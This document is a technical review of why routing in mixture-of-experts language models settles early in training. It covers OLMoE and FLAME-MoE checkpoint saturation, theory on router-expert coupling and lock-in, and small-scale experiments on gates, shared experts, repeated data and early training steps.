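### Whether the top choice settles before the full set

The two measurements disagree about the expert with the highest score. In OLMoE, it settles more slowly than the set of eight. In *FLAME-MoE*, saturation is higher when fewer experts are counted, so the top choice is the most consistent.

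Correcting for chance agreement would not resolve this, because it would narrow the difference in OLMoE but widen the one in *FLAME-MoE*. Chance agreement adds more to the score when eight experts are counted than when one is.

Either the top choice or the full set of eight experts can settle first, depending on how the router's scores are spaced. Suppose eight experts score between 2.0 and 2.1 for a token and all the others score below zero. Small changes during training will reorder the eight, so the top choice keeps changing while the set stays the same. Now suppose one expert scores 4 and the next twenty score between 1.0 and 1.1. The top choice then stays the same while the other seven keep changing. OLMoE behaves more like the first case and FLAME-MoE more like the second. Measuring the gaps between scores at both models' checkpoints would show whether score spacing is the reason.

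The reason for this difference is less clear. Much of FLAME-MoE's setup comes from OLMoE, which rules out some obvious explanations. Both models have 64 experts per layer and use the same coefficients for the load-balancing loss and the z-loss. Their training data is also similar. FLAME-MoE was trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus that makes up about 95% of OLMoE's data.

The shared experts are a real difference between the models. *FLAME-MoE* describes its models as choosing eight experts per token, but two of the eight process every token and the router chooses only the other six, and an appendix reports top-6 saturation. This makes the top-8 figure hard to interpret. If it includes the two shared experts, they match at every checkpoint and raise the figure, which would work against the reported ordering. If it instead counts the eight experts with the highest router scores, two of them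 never processed the token and may be less stable. That could lower the top-8 figure, but it would not explain why top-1 saturation is higher than top-2 and top-4. Shared experts might also affect the router more directly. If they do the work that all tokens need, one of the remaining experts may stand out more clearly for each token, but neither paper tests this.

Run length seems the more likely explanation. OLMoE's values compare routing across trillions of tokens, long enough for experts within a favored set to change rank while the set stays the same. FLAME-MoE's values span at most about 21 billion tokens, and the top-ranked expert may keep its rank over so short a period. Comparing OLMoE's routing at step 5,000 with its routing at step 10,000, instead of with the final model's, would test this. If the top choice is more stable than the set of eight over that interval, run length would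 explain much of the disagreement. The OLMoE repository includes the script that produced the published saturation values, so the test would mostly require running the two checkpoints.

Until someone does this, the finding that the top choice settles last should not be generalized beyond OLMoE.

### The stretch before the first checkpoint

A router with random weights should agree with the final one only by chance, so top-8 saturation in OLMoE presumably began near 12.5%. It had reached about 60% in the most saturated layers by the first released checkpoint, and about 80% by 40% of the way through training. About 70% of that rise therefore came before the first released checkpoint. The checkpoints that made OLMoE the standard model for studying routing mostly show what happened after the assignments had formed.

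OLMoE's warm-up ended at step 2,500, halfway to the first checkpoint, so we can't tell from the released weights whether routing forms during warm-up, as Xue and colleagues guessed. We also can't tell whether agreement with the final model rose gradually or suddenly, or whether the later layers were ahead from the beginning. The starting value of 12.5% assumes that agreement begins at chance, but it would begin higher if the random starting weights influence which expert ends up with which tokens.

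FLAME-MoE comes closer, with the first checkpoint of its largest model at about 1,100 steps, or 2.3 billion tokens. But warm-up had ended about 1,000 steps earlier, and only two or three of the model's ten checkpoints fall within the sharp early rise.

More recently, Zhou and colleagues studied OLMoE using far more checkpoints than the original four, but theirs also begin at 20 billion tokens. The sets of neurons that matter for different domains were already distinct by then, so this organization had also begun to form before the first checkpoint.

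Newer open releases do not always include early checkpoints. Ai2's 2026 *EMO* trained a new kind of mixture-of-experts model and a standard one for comparison, each with 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters, on the same data as OLMoE. The listed weights come from the ends of training runs, except that the standard model is also available after 1 trillion tokens, before a final 50 billion tokens of annealing, in which the learning rate normally falls toward zero. Comparing the standard model's two versions would show how much annealing changes the routing and help interpret saturation near the end of a run. Instella-MoE, another open model from 2026 that Zhou and colleagues studied, comes with only a few checkpoints, taken at the boundaries between training stages. Better evidence about the first few thousand steps comes from smaller models that researchers trained themselves and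 saved much more often.

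## Theory of why routing settles early

By OLMoE's first released checkpoint, its most settled layers were already more than halfway to their final routing. Theory can suggest what happened before then. It has to explain both why a router keeps sending similar tokens to the same expert, which gets better at handling them, and why this arrangement forms in the first small part of training. Most of the theory addresses the first question, and a good answer to it may not explain the timing.

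### How a router row comes to match its expert

Ahrac and colleagues work out what a single token does to the router and to the expert that processes it. Write $r_i$ for expert $i$'s row of the router matrix, so that its score is $z_i = r_i \cdot x$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$, and let $w_{i,k}$ be the input weights of the expert's $k$-th neuron, which is row $k$ of its first matrix $W_1$. For a chosen expert, the chain rule gives

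$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = p_i\,\big(g\cdot E_i(x) - g\cdot y\big)\;x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,k}} = p_i\,\big(W_2^{\top} g\big)_k\,\varphi'(w_{i,k}\cdot x)\;x$$

In both formulas, the final $x$ is multiplied by a single number. Gated experts have a different number, but the form is the same. The router row and the input weights of every neuron in the expert therefore move along the same line, toward the token's hidden state or away from it. After many tokens, each of these weight vectors equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of the hidden states the expert has processed. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

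Suppose a later token has the hidden state $x'$. The earlier update has changed both the token's score for expert $i$ and the input to each of the expert's neurons in proportion to $x \cdot x'$. The expert therefore now responds differently to the same tokens that the router now scores differently.

When an expert does not run on a token, only its router row can get an update, depending on which experts the softmax covers. Ahrac and colleagues apply the softmax only to the chosen experts, so the prediction loss gives the other rows no gradient. OLMoE's softmax covers all 64 experts, so the row of an unselected expert $j$ gets the gradient $-p_j\,(g\cdot y)\,x$. This gradient has the same sign for every unselected expert. It depends on what the chosen experts computed and contains no information about what expert $j$ would have computed for the token. The load-balancing loss also updates every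 row, which weakens the match between rows and experts.

A layer with two experts shows how a small preference can grow. The layer picks one expert per token and takes the softmax over both experts' scores. If the softmax covered only the chosen expert, its weight would always be 1 and the router would learn nothing from the prediction error. For one token, whose hidden state has length 1, the router gives expert 1 a score of 0.1 and expert 2 a score of 0. Each expert is linear and would output 0.5 for this token. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 1.

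If the target is 1, expert 1's output has the right sign but is too small. One update raises the gap between the scores from 0.10 to 0.28 and expert 1's output from 0.50 to 0.89. The token is now more likely to stay with expert 1, whose output is also closer to the target.

If the target is −1, the first choice does not last:

| Step | Score gap (expert 1 minus expert 2) | Expert chosen | Its output before the update | Its output after |
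|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −0.21 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 1 | −0.64 | −1.00 |

At step 1, expert 1 pushes the output the wrong way, so the update lowers its score and the router sends the token to expert 2. The same thing happens there, and the token returns to expert 1. The update at step 1 also trained expert 1, so its output now has the right sign, and the router's preference for it grows from then on. Reinforcing a preference for an expert therefore requires $g \cdot E_i(x) < g \cdot y$, meaning the expert's output must lower the loss by more than the layer's whole output does. The router's initial preference can reverse, and one update may be enough to make a poorly matched expert a good match for the token.

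Real training departs somewhat from these equations because AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales each coordinate separately and adds momentum and weight decay. Its updates therefore don't point exactly along $x$, and rows with no gradient can still move. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge that shared histories make alignment likely under AdamW but don't guarantee it.

The equations hold at every training step, so they don't explain why routing settles early. Coupling explains why a router and its experts end up consistent with each other, but this would happen whether routing settled in the first 1% of training or kept drifting to the end while the experts adapted.

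### Testing the match in trained models

If router rows and their experts share a training history, a token with a higher score for an expert should also produce larger preactivations in that expert (the inputs to its neurons before the nonlinear function). Ahrac and colleagues tested this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They recorded the router score and preactivation size for each chosen expert, and higher scores went with larger preactivations in all three models.

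The comparison between chosen and unchosen experts is less consistent. Gated experts have two input matrices, "gate" and "up". In OLMoE, both matrices gave larger preactivations for chosen experts in all 16 layers. In Qwen3, the gate matrix did so in all 48 layers, but the up matrix in only 13. In DeepSeek's model, the up matrix did so in 39 of 40 layers and the gate matrix in 22. The routers in these larger models evidently do not just pick the experts that respond most strongly.

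Ahrac and colleagues also checked whether the experts use the information in the router's direction. One layer at a time, they removed the component along the router row from the experts' input, leaving the choice of experts and the gate weights unchanged. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction taken from the same experts' weights. In the remaining layer, the loss fell slightly. The router's direction is therefore important to the experts but rarely the most important, since in only one layer did removing it do more harm than removing any of the other 32 directions they tried.

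The earliest of eleven OLMoE checkpoints, at step 5,000, already showed the correlation between scores and preactivations. For the up matrix, the correlation was close to its peak by then. For the gate matrix, it kept rising until step 20,000, about 1.6% of the way through training. Both correlations then declined but stayed positive. Ahrac and colleagues followed a smaller model from initialization and found the same rise and partial decline.

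The match between router and experts therefore forms in the same early period as the assignments. This would be expected if each helps produce the other, but the shared timing doesn't establish that they are connected. The decline in the correlation is harder to explain this way, because OLMoE's routing kept most of its early assignments while the correlation fell. The strength of the match therefore probably doesn't keep the assignments stable.

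### A router made of running averages

If a router row is roughly a summary of the hidden states its expert has processed, an explicit summary should be able to replace it. Ahrac and colleagues built such a router, with no trained weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states sent to it, and each token goes to the experts whose averages are closest to it in direction, with offsets to balance the load. Each update gives the old average 99% of the weight and the new tokens 1%.

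The four models compared had about 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens each, and differed only in their routing rule. Training perplexity was 15.40 with the running averages and 15.01 with a learned router and bias-based balancing. That gap is small but not trivial. It is about five times the increase from switching the learned router to a load-balancing loss, which gave 15.09. The running averages spread the load more evenly, with the busiest expert carrying 4% more than an average share, against 8% for the learned router. They did worst on rare words and on tokens near the boundary between experts, which a group's average represents poorly.

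Unlike the coupling equations, this result bears on why routing settles early. One possible explanation is that a router row is a long sum, so after a million similar terms, a few more hardly change its direction. That explanation doesn't apply to a running average that keeps 99% at each update, because it loses half its old content in about 69 updates, and these runs lasted 21,000 steps. If its assignments still settle early, the cause must be that each expert keeps receiving similar hidden states, which keep its average where it was. Measuring router saturation for both kinds of router over the same run would separate the two explanations.

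### Proofs for data that comes in clusters

Other papers prove that, on simplified data, training divides tasks sensibly among the experts. The original argument, from *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022), has two stages.

In the first stage, exploration, the router's weights start at zero and random noise determines almost all of the routing, so each expert sees a nearly even sample of all the clusters. The experts still become different because each one's random starting weights happen to align slightly better with one cluster than with the others, and the nonlinear function magnifies the difference. With a cubic nonlinearity, the alignment $a$ grows at a rate of roughly $a^2$. At that rate, if an expert starts with an alignment of 0.02 with one cluster and 0.01 with another, the first alignment reaches 1 when the second is only about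 0.02. By the end of this stage, every expert classifies one cluster almost perfectly but still makes many mistakes on the rest.

The second stage is router learning. Because the experts now differ, the router's gradients contain information about which expert suits which cluster, and the router learns to send each cluster to an expert that can handle it. The experts' random starting weights determine which expert gets each of the clusters present in the data.

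In one of Chen and colleagues' synthetic runs, eight experts each started with about 2,000 of 16,000 examples, which were drawn from four clusters. By the end, four experts each received one whole cluster and the other four received no examples. The proof instead predicts that experts suited to the same cluster will share it almost equally. With linear experts, which lack the magnifying step, the clusters stayed mixed together.

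Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extended the argument to regression and found that exploration has to be long. The experts need on the order of $d^{\,k-1}$ examples before the router can learn anything useful, where $d$ is the dimension of the input and $k \ge 3$ measures how hard the target function is to detect. The router then needs a single step on about $d$ examples. In their simulation, the experts trained for 3.5 million steps and the router for 300, and then the experts were restarted from random weights and trained for another 10 million.

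That last phase resembles the OLMoE checkpoints, where assignments are in place while experts are still changing. But Kawata and colleagues imposed the schedule. They did not train the router in the first phase and held it fixed in the third, so they assumed the router's stability in that phase rather than deriving it.

*Guided by the Experts* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2025) removed that restriction and trained the router and experts together. Its theorem concerns a model learning to imitate a "teacher" model of the same form. Each expert still moves first, beginning to align with a part of the teacher, and its router weights follow. The pairs of expert and router row align one after another, and a pair that has aligned stays aligned while the others are still near their starting point. If language models behave this way, each expert's saturation should rise in sharp steps, at different times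 for different experts, even where the layer average looks smooth.

The three proofs rest on quite different assumptions:

| | Chen and colleagues | Kawata and colleagues | Liao and Kyrillidis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patches with mutually orthogonal signals, plus noise | Gaussian, with a different center for each cluster | Gaussian, without clusters |
| Experts | Small convolutional networks with a cubic nonlinearity | Two-layer networks | One cubic neuron each |
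| Routing | One expert per input, with added noise | One expert per input, later every expert with a nonnegative score | Every expert processes every input |
| Training | Router and experts together, with expert updates scaled to equal size | Separate phases | Router and experts together |

They share an order of events, in which experts first develop rough specializations and the router then quickly learns to use them. This could explain why routing settles early, because the router only needs the experts to differ slightly, not to be good. Routing could settle in the first 1% of training while the experts keep improving at their roles for the rest of it.

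But some of the assumptions fail in language models. A router that starts from random weights, without noise, sends each token to particular experts from the first step, so it does not explore the experts evenly. Chen and colleagues warn that in this case experts can amplify an early routing mistake, because they train on whatever the router sends them. Routing might then settle even earlier than in the proofs, but around arbitrary choices.

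The proofs also assume that the router's input stays the same throughout training. In a transformer, this is closest to true in the first layer, yet that layer settles most slowly in OLMoE, so something outside the proofs must slow it down.

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, did include attention and used sentences built from templates. They proved that weights exist that let a one-layer model send each kind of factual question to its own expert. They did not show that training finds those weights, let alone that it finds them early.

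### Collapse, lock-in and recovery as dynamics

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, dropped the data altogether and kept only the feedback loop. Two experts each have a score. An expert's score gets a boost whenever the router picks it, and both scores decay toward zero. For small steps, the difference $s$ between the scores follows

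$$\dot{s} = a \tanh\frac{s}{2\tau} - \gamma s + h$$

where $a$ is the strength of the boost, $\gamma$ the rate of decay, $\tau$ the softmax temperature (a higher one makes the choice more even) and $h$ any outside advantage of expert 1.

With no outside advantage, the outcome depends on whether $a$ exceeds $2\gamma\tau$. Below that threshold, any difference between the experts dies out and they share the load equally. Above it, the equal state becomes unstable and two unequal ones appear, a change called a pitchfork bifurcation. With $\gamma = \tau = 1$ and $a = 3$, a small initial difference doubles about every 1.4 units of time at first, then levels off with the favored expert receiving 93% of the tokens.

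The lopsided states also resist correction. At $a = 3$, an outside advantage for the other expert has no lasting effect until it passes 0.42, when the load suddenly flips. At $a = 4$, the threshold is 1.07. The load therefore depends on its history (hysteresis), and the effect of an early accident can persist long after conditions have changed. Of all the theory here, this comes closest to describing lock-in, with fast growth followed by resistance to change.

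In Kiselev's model, though, experts compete for the total load, and the router does not look at the token. The model therefore doesn't explain why particular tokens keep going to the same experts. A strong enough balancing force also removes its lopsided states, yet OLMoE's routing settled even though it had a balancing loss and spread its load. Applying the same equation separately to each kind of token could plausibly explain this, since expert 1 could get the commas and expert 2 the verbs while the total load stayed even, but Kiselev does not derive that result. The model also assumes that a visit always raises an expert's score, whereas in the two-expert example above a visit could just as well lower it.

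*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) includes the loss in its model, where a router mixes the outputs of several experts to match a single target. The router can collapse onto the few experts whose mixture comes closest to the target if the experts never change. But if the experts also train, at any positive rate, every expert keeps some probability, because the experts eventually remove the error by themselves and the router's gradient disappears with it. In this model, the distance that the scores still have to move shrinks exponentially with time.

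In this account, routing can stop changing without self-reinforcement, because no error is left to correct. This holds exactly only when the loss can reach zero, which a language model's loss cannot do because text is not fully predictable. But a language model's loss falls fastest at the start of training, so a weaker version of the effect could contribute to early settling.

Xu and colleagues also calculated how long a neglected expert takes to recover. With two experts, its probability $x$ grows at the rate $2x^2(1-x)^2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the expert's current advantage. The softmax contributes one factor of $x(1-x)$ when it turns the loss into gradients on the scores and another when it turns score changes back into probabilities. For a constant advantage of 1, rising from 1% to 50% takes about 54 units of time, and rising from 0.1% to 50% takes about 506. With more experts, recovery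 can be much faster if the experts the router uses most have the least helpful outputs.

A confident router therefore changes its assignments slowly, which helps to explain why they persist. This argument does not apply to tokens that are nearly tied between experts. It also assumes that unchosen experts still get a gradient, but they get none from the prediction loss when the softmax covers only the chosen experts.

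Xu and colleagues then tested recovery in a small transformer with eight experts per layer, two used per token and no balancing. They suppressed one expert until its average probability was between 0.5% and 4%, then resumed training. In some runs, they also averaged the gradients that one class of news text sends to the suppressed expert's row and to its main competitor's, so that this text no longer favored either expert. Recovery to 5% took an average of 796 steps in the ordinary runs, counting runs that had not recovered by step 1,024 as 1,024, and 44 steps longer with the averaged gradients. The delay shows that differences between the experts' gradients help a neglected expert recover, though most of the recovery evidently had other causes. The experiment also shows that a low probability early in training need not be permanent.

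### Whether an unfamiliar expert raises the loss

OpenMoE suggests a simpler explanation for the fixed preferences it reports. Once a token usually goes to one expert, sending it to an unfamiliar one may raise the loss a lot, so training would push the token back to its usual expert.

The first half of this is plausible. In Chen and colleagues' proof, experts make many more errors on clusters outside their own once exploration ends. Coupling gives a reason to expect the same in a language model, because an expert's neurons adapt to the tokens it receives. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) describes exceptions, in which an expert is critical for some hard tokens even though the router can give it low scores.

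The second half is weaker because ordinary training computes the loss only for the experts that actually ran. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) makes this point about load balancing, which gives the router no information about which alternative would have lowered the loss on a particular token. A penalty for going to an unfamiliar expert can push a token back only if the token goes there, for instance when two scores are close or a balancing offset shifts. Training then lowers the router's score for the expert that did badly. If a token never goes to an unfamiliar expert, there is no such correction, and the router can't learn that the expert would have done better.

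Under this guess, then, tokens are pushed back to the experts they already have. That could explain why OpenMoE's preferences survived a change of data and of training objective, but not how they first formed, because it assumes tokens already have familiar experts. The guess could still help explain when routing settles if the loss penalty for switching experts becomes large very early. Researchers could check this by forcing tokens onto their next-ranked experts at a series of early checkpoints and recording how much the loss rises. If the guess is right, the penalty should appear around the time the assignments stop changing.

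## Training runs that vary the data, the gate or the early steps

OLMoE's released checkpoints begin after most of the routing has settled, and a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with one factor changed. In smaller runs, researchers can save checkpoints every few hundred steps and retrain with different data, a different gate or different early steps.

### The first few hundred steps

Jha and colleagues came closest to covering the period before OLMoE's first checkpoint. They trained models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters on 20 tokens per active parameter, so their largest models stop at 20 billion tokens, about where OLMoE's checkpoints begin. They used data from OLMoE's training mix and the same coefficients for the load-balancing loss and z-loss. They measured how many tokens kept the same top expert between checkpoints 200 steps apart.

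In the 80-million-parameter model with 64 experts, about 2% of tokens had the same top expert at step 200 as in the untrained model, which is the level expected by chance. The router's random initial choices therefore had no visible effect on which expert ranked first at step 200. Between steps 200 and 400, 60% of tokens kept their top expert, and between steps 400 and 600 more than 75% did. This share stayed above 90% in the second half of training and ended above 95%. The other model sizes and expert counts showed a similar pattern.

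It is unclear how early in the run this happened. Jha and colleagues place step 400 at 10% of training, which implies a run of 4,000 steps. But they also list a batch of 512 passages of 2,048 tokens, and at that size the model's 1.6 billion tokens last only about 1,526 steps. Step 400 would then be 26% of the way through. (The 10% would fit their 200-million models, which trained for longer.)

On either reading, the learning rate was still rising, because warm-up lasted 2,000 steps. A shrinking learning rate therefore can't explain the early rise in stability, which happened while the weight updates were getting larger. The timing also fits Xue and colleagues' guess that OpenMoE learned its routing around warm-up, although agreement between neighboring checkpoints doesn't show that the assignments lasted.

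Two other papers also describe this early instability. *Grouter* (2026) compares neighboring checkpoints, such as those at 1 and 2 billion tokens, and finds that the chosen experts and the router's scores change a lot at first and then stabilize. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that routing can start out nearly random and go through sharp, short-lived changes before it stabilizes, so training speed measured during that period may be misleading.

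### Repeated data and the experts' shards

Jha and colleagues measured stability to explain why repeating training data harms mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. With all-unique data, their 80-million-parameter model with 64 experts had an average held-out loss of 4.46, against 4.81 for a dense model with the same active parameters. When both models were trained for 32 passes over a smaller dataset, with the same total number of tokens, the mixture-of-experts model had the higher loss, at 6.32 against 5.48.

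They infer that once routing settles, each expert trains on a nearly fixed shard of the data. This model trains on 1.6 billion tokens in total, so with 32 passes over the same data, only 50 million tokens are unique. Each token goes to 4 of the 64 experts, so if the load is even, an expert trains on about 3.1 million unique tokens, 32 times each. If the router instead reassigned tokens at random on every pass, an expert would process about 87% of the 50 million at least once, 14 times as many as with fixed routing. A dense feed-forward layer processes all of them.

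The stability figures support this account over short spans. One pass through the 50 million tokens takes fewer than 200 steps, so 95% stability over 200 steps means few tokens change their top expert from one pass to the next. However, the measurement uses held-out text and covers only the top expert of the four.

Repetition also made routing slightly more stable. The difference appeared after step 600 and grew with the number of repetitions, up to about 16 or 32. Beyond that, the router seemed to destabilize. Models trained on unique data also had very stable routing, so stability alone does not produce the overfitting.

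Repetition changed what the experts learned more than it changed the routing. Going from 1 to 32 repetitions multiplied the median increase in loss from zeroing one expert by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128. Repetition also hurt models with more experts more, so this loss increase tracks the harm from repetition better than routing stability does. A model can therefore become much more dependent on individual experts while its routing hardly changes.

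Dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of each layer's output during training, gives a further test. It greatly reduced overfitting, and it lowered the median knockout cost at every repetition rate. Its effect on routing is less certain because Jha and colleagues describe it in three incompatible ways:

- In the main text, they report that with 64 repetitions, models with dropout had less settled routing than models without it.
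- In the conclusion, they write that dropout does not affect how settled routing is.
- In an appendix caption, they write that stability at the end of training increases with the dropout rate.

The caption is probably right, because the sentence in the main text continues "even though they overfit far less", which works as a contrast only if the routing was *more* settled. They suggest that dropout reduces overfitting mainly through its effect on the functions the experts learn. That explanation holds if dropout left routing stability unchanged or raised it, but if dropout lowered stability, looser routing could be part of the reason it helps.

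They also tried applying random noise to the router's input, which had no clear effect on performance. This would be evidence against the fixed-shard explanation if the noise moved many tokens to other experts. But the noise multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state separately, so much of its effect on a score may cancel over hundreds of coordinates. Deliberately changing the assignments between training passes would test the explanation more directly.

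Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *LibMoE*, tested whether experts can replace one another. In trained models, they swapped each token's top expert for the best-ranked expert the router had not chosen. Accuracy summed over the language benchmarks fell by about 85 to 140 percentage points in all seven designs, so the experts are evidently not interchangeable by the end of training. The test doesn't show when they stopped being interchangeable, which we would need to know to tell whether a penalty for using unfamiliar experts explains why routing settles early.

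### Softmax gates, sigmoid gates and shared experts

Routing also settles at different speeds under different gates. In *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen and colleagues compared the usual softmax with the normalized sigmoid gate that DeepSeek-V3 uses. The sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other experts, and the layer then rescales the chosen experts' values to sum to 1:

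$$g_i = \frac{\sigma(z_i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \sigma(z_j)}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In the toy layer, the chosen experts had scores of 2 and 1. A softmax over these scores gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269, while the normalized sigmoid gives 0.546 and 0.454. Both functions preserve the order of the scores, so switching gates in a finished model would not change which experts run. The gate affects the assignments only through training, by changing the gradients that reach the router and the experts.

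They trained each gate with and without shared experts, which process every token. They trained the 158-million-parameter models on 6.5 billion tokens and the 679-million-parameter models on 26.2 billion. All the models had 66 experts and used eight per token. In the versions with shared experts, two of those eight were shared and the router chose the other six.

After 5% of training, saturation had reached up to about 60%. The sigmoid models saturated faster than the softmax models and had lower change rates between checkpoints, at both sizes and with or without shared experts. Their layers also differed less from one another in how fast they settled. Prediction quality was nearly the same:

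| Perplexity | 158 million parameters | 679 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 13.63 | 9.51 |
| Sigmoid | 13.61 | 9.46 |
| Softmax, two shared experts | 13.49 | 9.52 |
| Sigmoid, two shared experts | 13.42 | 9.49 |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the sigmoid gate makes routing converge sooner and the experts specialize more consistently. A simpler possibility is that the router's weights change less. A router that learned slowly throughout training would also have a low change rate, and its early assignments would mostly match its final ones whether or not they were good. The differences in perplexity are too small to decide between these explanations. Training the softmax router at several learning rates would show how much of the gap between the two routers comes from the size of their updates.

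*LibMoE* reports perplexities for these four designs that are identical to those in the table, so it probably analyzes the same runs and is not an independent replication. The change rate fell during training in all seven designs, but shared experts did not improve stability when training started from random weights. The paper's explanation is that the router has to keep adapting to shared experts that are still changing.

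*LibMoE* tested this by copying only the shared expert from a trained model and starting all other weights at random. The change rate was lower than in the other designs, though the advantage shrank as training went on. This is one of the few experiments in which routing became steadier after a change outside the router. However, a trained shared expert is also more capable than a random one, and may leave the routed experts less to do.

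The choice of text strongly affects these readings. For the small models, the plotted change rates are roughly between 50% and 80% on validation text but between 25% and 38% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The checkpoints are a tenth of the run apart, so higher rates than Jha and colleagues found are expected, but this spacing can't explain the difference between the two texts, since both were run through the same checkpoints. A stability figure from a single source of text may therefore be a poor guide to stability on other text.

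### How long the effects of early training last

Jha and colleagues found no trace of the untrained router's choices by step 200, but structure built into the router's starting weights can last through training. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained toy models with 20 input features and four experts. In one setup, the router's starting weights assigned the first five features to the first expert, the next five to the second, and so on. After training, the first expert gave four of its original five features a clean representation of their own. Ordinary random starting weights have no such organization to preserve.

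In *LibMoE*, routers that started with smaller random weights spread tokens more evenly across experts over the first 1,000 steps, under the same balancing loss. This result is only about load and doesn't show whether the final assignments differ.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report evidence of a lasting effect at large scale in a technical post. They trained models with 60 billion and 180 billion parameters. The smaller model has 768 routed experts per layer and uses 8 of them per token, plus a shared expert. Its training and validation losses fell normally, and its expert load looked balanced. But after an initial rise, the weights of the routed experts in the lower layers shrank, in places to below a tenth of their starting size. Disabling every routed expert in an affected layer then barely changed the model's quality.

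The shrinking comes from the optimizer, AdamW. It divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, and also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The constant is normally negligible, but if a weight's gradients are around $10^{-10}$, it dominates, and the update is only about 1% of its usual size while the shrinking continues at full strength. Lowering the constant to $10^{-12}$ or switching to the Muon optimizer kept the weights from collapsing. Performance on downstream tasks did not improve accordingly, so preserving an expert's weights did not make it useful.

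Jin and colleagues conclude that the roles of the lower layers form in a critical early period. If later layers learn to do without a lower layer, its experts receive almost no learning signal and have difficulty recovering. As a remedy, they add a temporary auxiliary loss. For the first few thousand steps, the output of the first mixture-of-experts layer also goes directly to the component that predicts the next token, and training penalizes errors in the resulting predictions. Later layers can't reduce this penalty, so the first layer has to learn something useful, which the later layers can then come to depend on.

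The 180-billion-parameter model was trained with this loss for the first 4,000 of its 135,000 steps, or 3% of training. The lower-layer experts did not collapse after the loss was removed, the load was more even, and scores on the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro rose by 2.8 and 4.8 points. This is strong evidence that early training has lasting effects, but weaker evidence for a critical period, because a loss that helps at any time would also help early. Showing that the period is critical would require applying the loss for 4,000 steps later in training and finding that it has much less effect.

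These results concern whether experts contribute, not whether tokens keep the same experts.

### A late change in a bilingual model

Most of these runs keep the mix of data constant. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) changed it halfway through training in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. Their model has 86.4 million parameters, and four of its eight layers each have a router with eight experts. They trained it for 16 epochs of 300,000 sentences each. The first eight epochs were entirely in English. German made up 20% of the ninth, and its share then rose by five percentage points per epoch until it reached 50%.

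They tracked the mutual information between the router's probabilities and three categories of word: irregular forms, regular grammatical forms, and words that organize clauses. The mutual information rose quickly and leveled off, as expected if routing settles early. After epoch 8 it fell in every routed layer and then leveled off again, while the probabilities became more evenly spread over the experts.

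This late change in routing began exactly when German entered the data, so it shows that routing that has leveled off can respond to new data. It gives no reason to think the routing would have shifted by itself. The drop does not simply come from averaging two languages with different patterns, because the score was also low for each language alone. At the end of training, the score in the most category-dependent layer was 0.10 for English, 0.14 for German and 0.11 for both together, out of a possible 1.10.

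In OpenMoE, by contrast, two word fragments kept their expert preferences after a large cut in the share of code. OpenMoE had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and its new mix changed only the proportions of the same kinds of text, whereas German was entirely new to the bilingual model. The measurements also differ, and mutual information can fall because the router's probabilities flatten, even if every token keeps its top expert.

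Gopinath and colleagues also trained models on a constant mix of 80% English and 20% German. With one random seed, routing in the same layer depended strongly on category in English (0.65) and weakly in German (0.11). With another seed, the dependence was stronger in German (0.21) than in English (0.08). Since the mix and the training method were the same, chance evidently helps determine what the routing comes to distinguish. Combined scores varied less between the staged runs (0.11 and 0.09) than between the constant-mix runs (0.26 and 0.11).

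Some of the pattern forms even when the router is not trained. In the staged setting, a router fixed at its random starting weights reached a score of 0.027, about a quarter of the trained router's score, while choosing experts at random gave 0.002. A fixed router can still send different categories to different experts because the hidden states it receives become more organized during training.

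### From small runs to trillions of tokens

The order of events probably carries over to large models. Assignments change rapidly at first and slowly afterward, later layers settle sooner, and the first layer lags. Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in their 679-million-parameter model, trained on 26.2 billion tokens, and OLMoE's checkpoints fit it over 5.1 trillion tokens.

The timing of saturation differs between models, whether we measure it as a share of training or in tokens. In the larger of Nguyen and colleagues' models, saturation was up to about 60% after 5% of training, or about 1.3 billion tokens. OLMoE's most settled layers were at about 60% after only 0.4% of training, but that was 21 billion tokens. Part of the difference arises because each model's saturation is measured relative to its own final state.

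The stability at the end of a small run can't be used to predict the stability of a long one either. OLMoE trained for another 6,100 intervals of 200 steps after its first checkpoint. If 5% of assignments had changed permanently in each interval, fewer than 1% would have remained after the first hundred intervals. Yet about 60% of the first checkpoint's assignments in the most settled layers matched the final model's. Changes must therefore become far rarer as training continues, or most of them must reverse. Comparing distant checkpoints within Jha and colleagues' runs would show whether reversals are already common in the first few thousand steps.

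Small models may also miss problems that appear with hundreds of experts per layer. Li, Jin and colleagues found that in the early layers of a model with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, the load can be balanced even though the router barely distinguishes between experts. The top-ranked expert and the eighth had nearly equal scores, so a small update could change which experts run.

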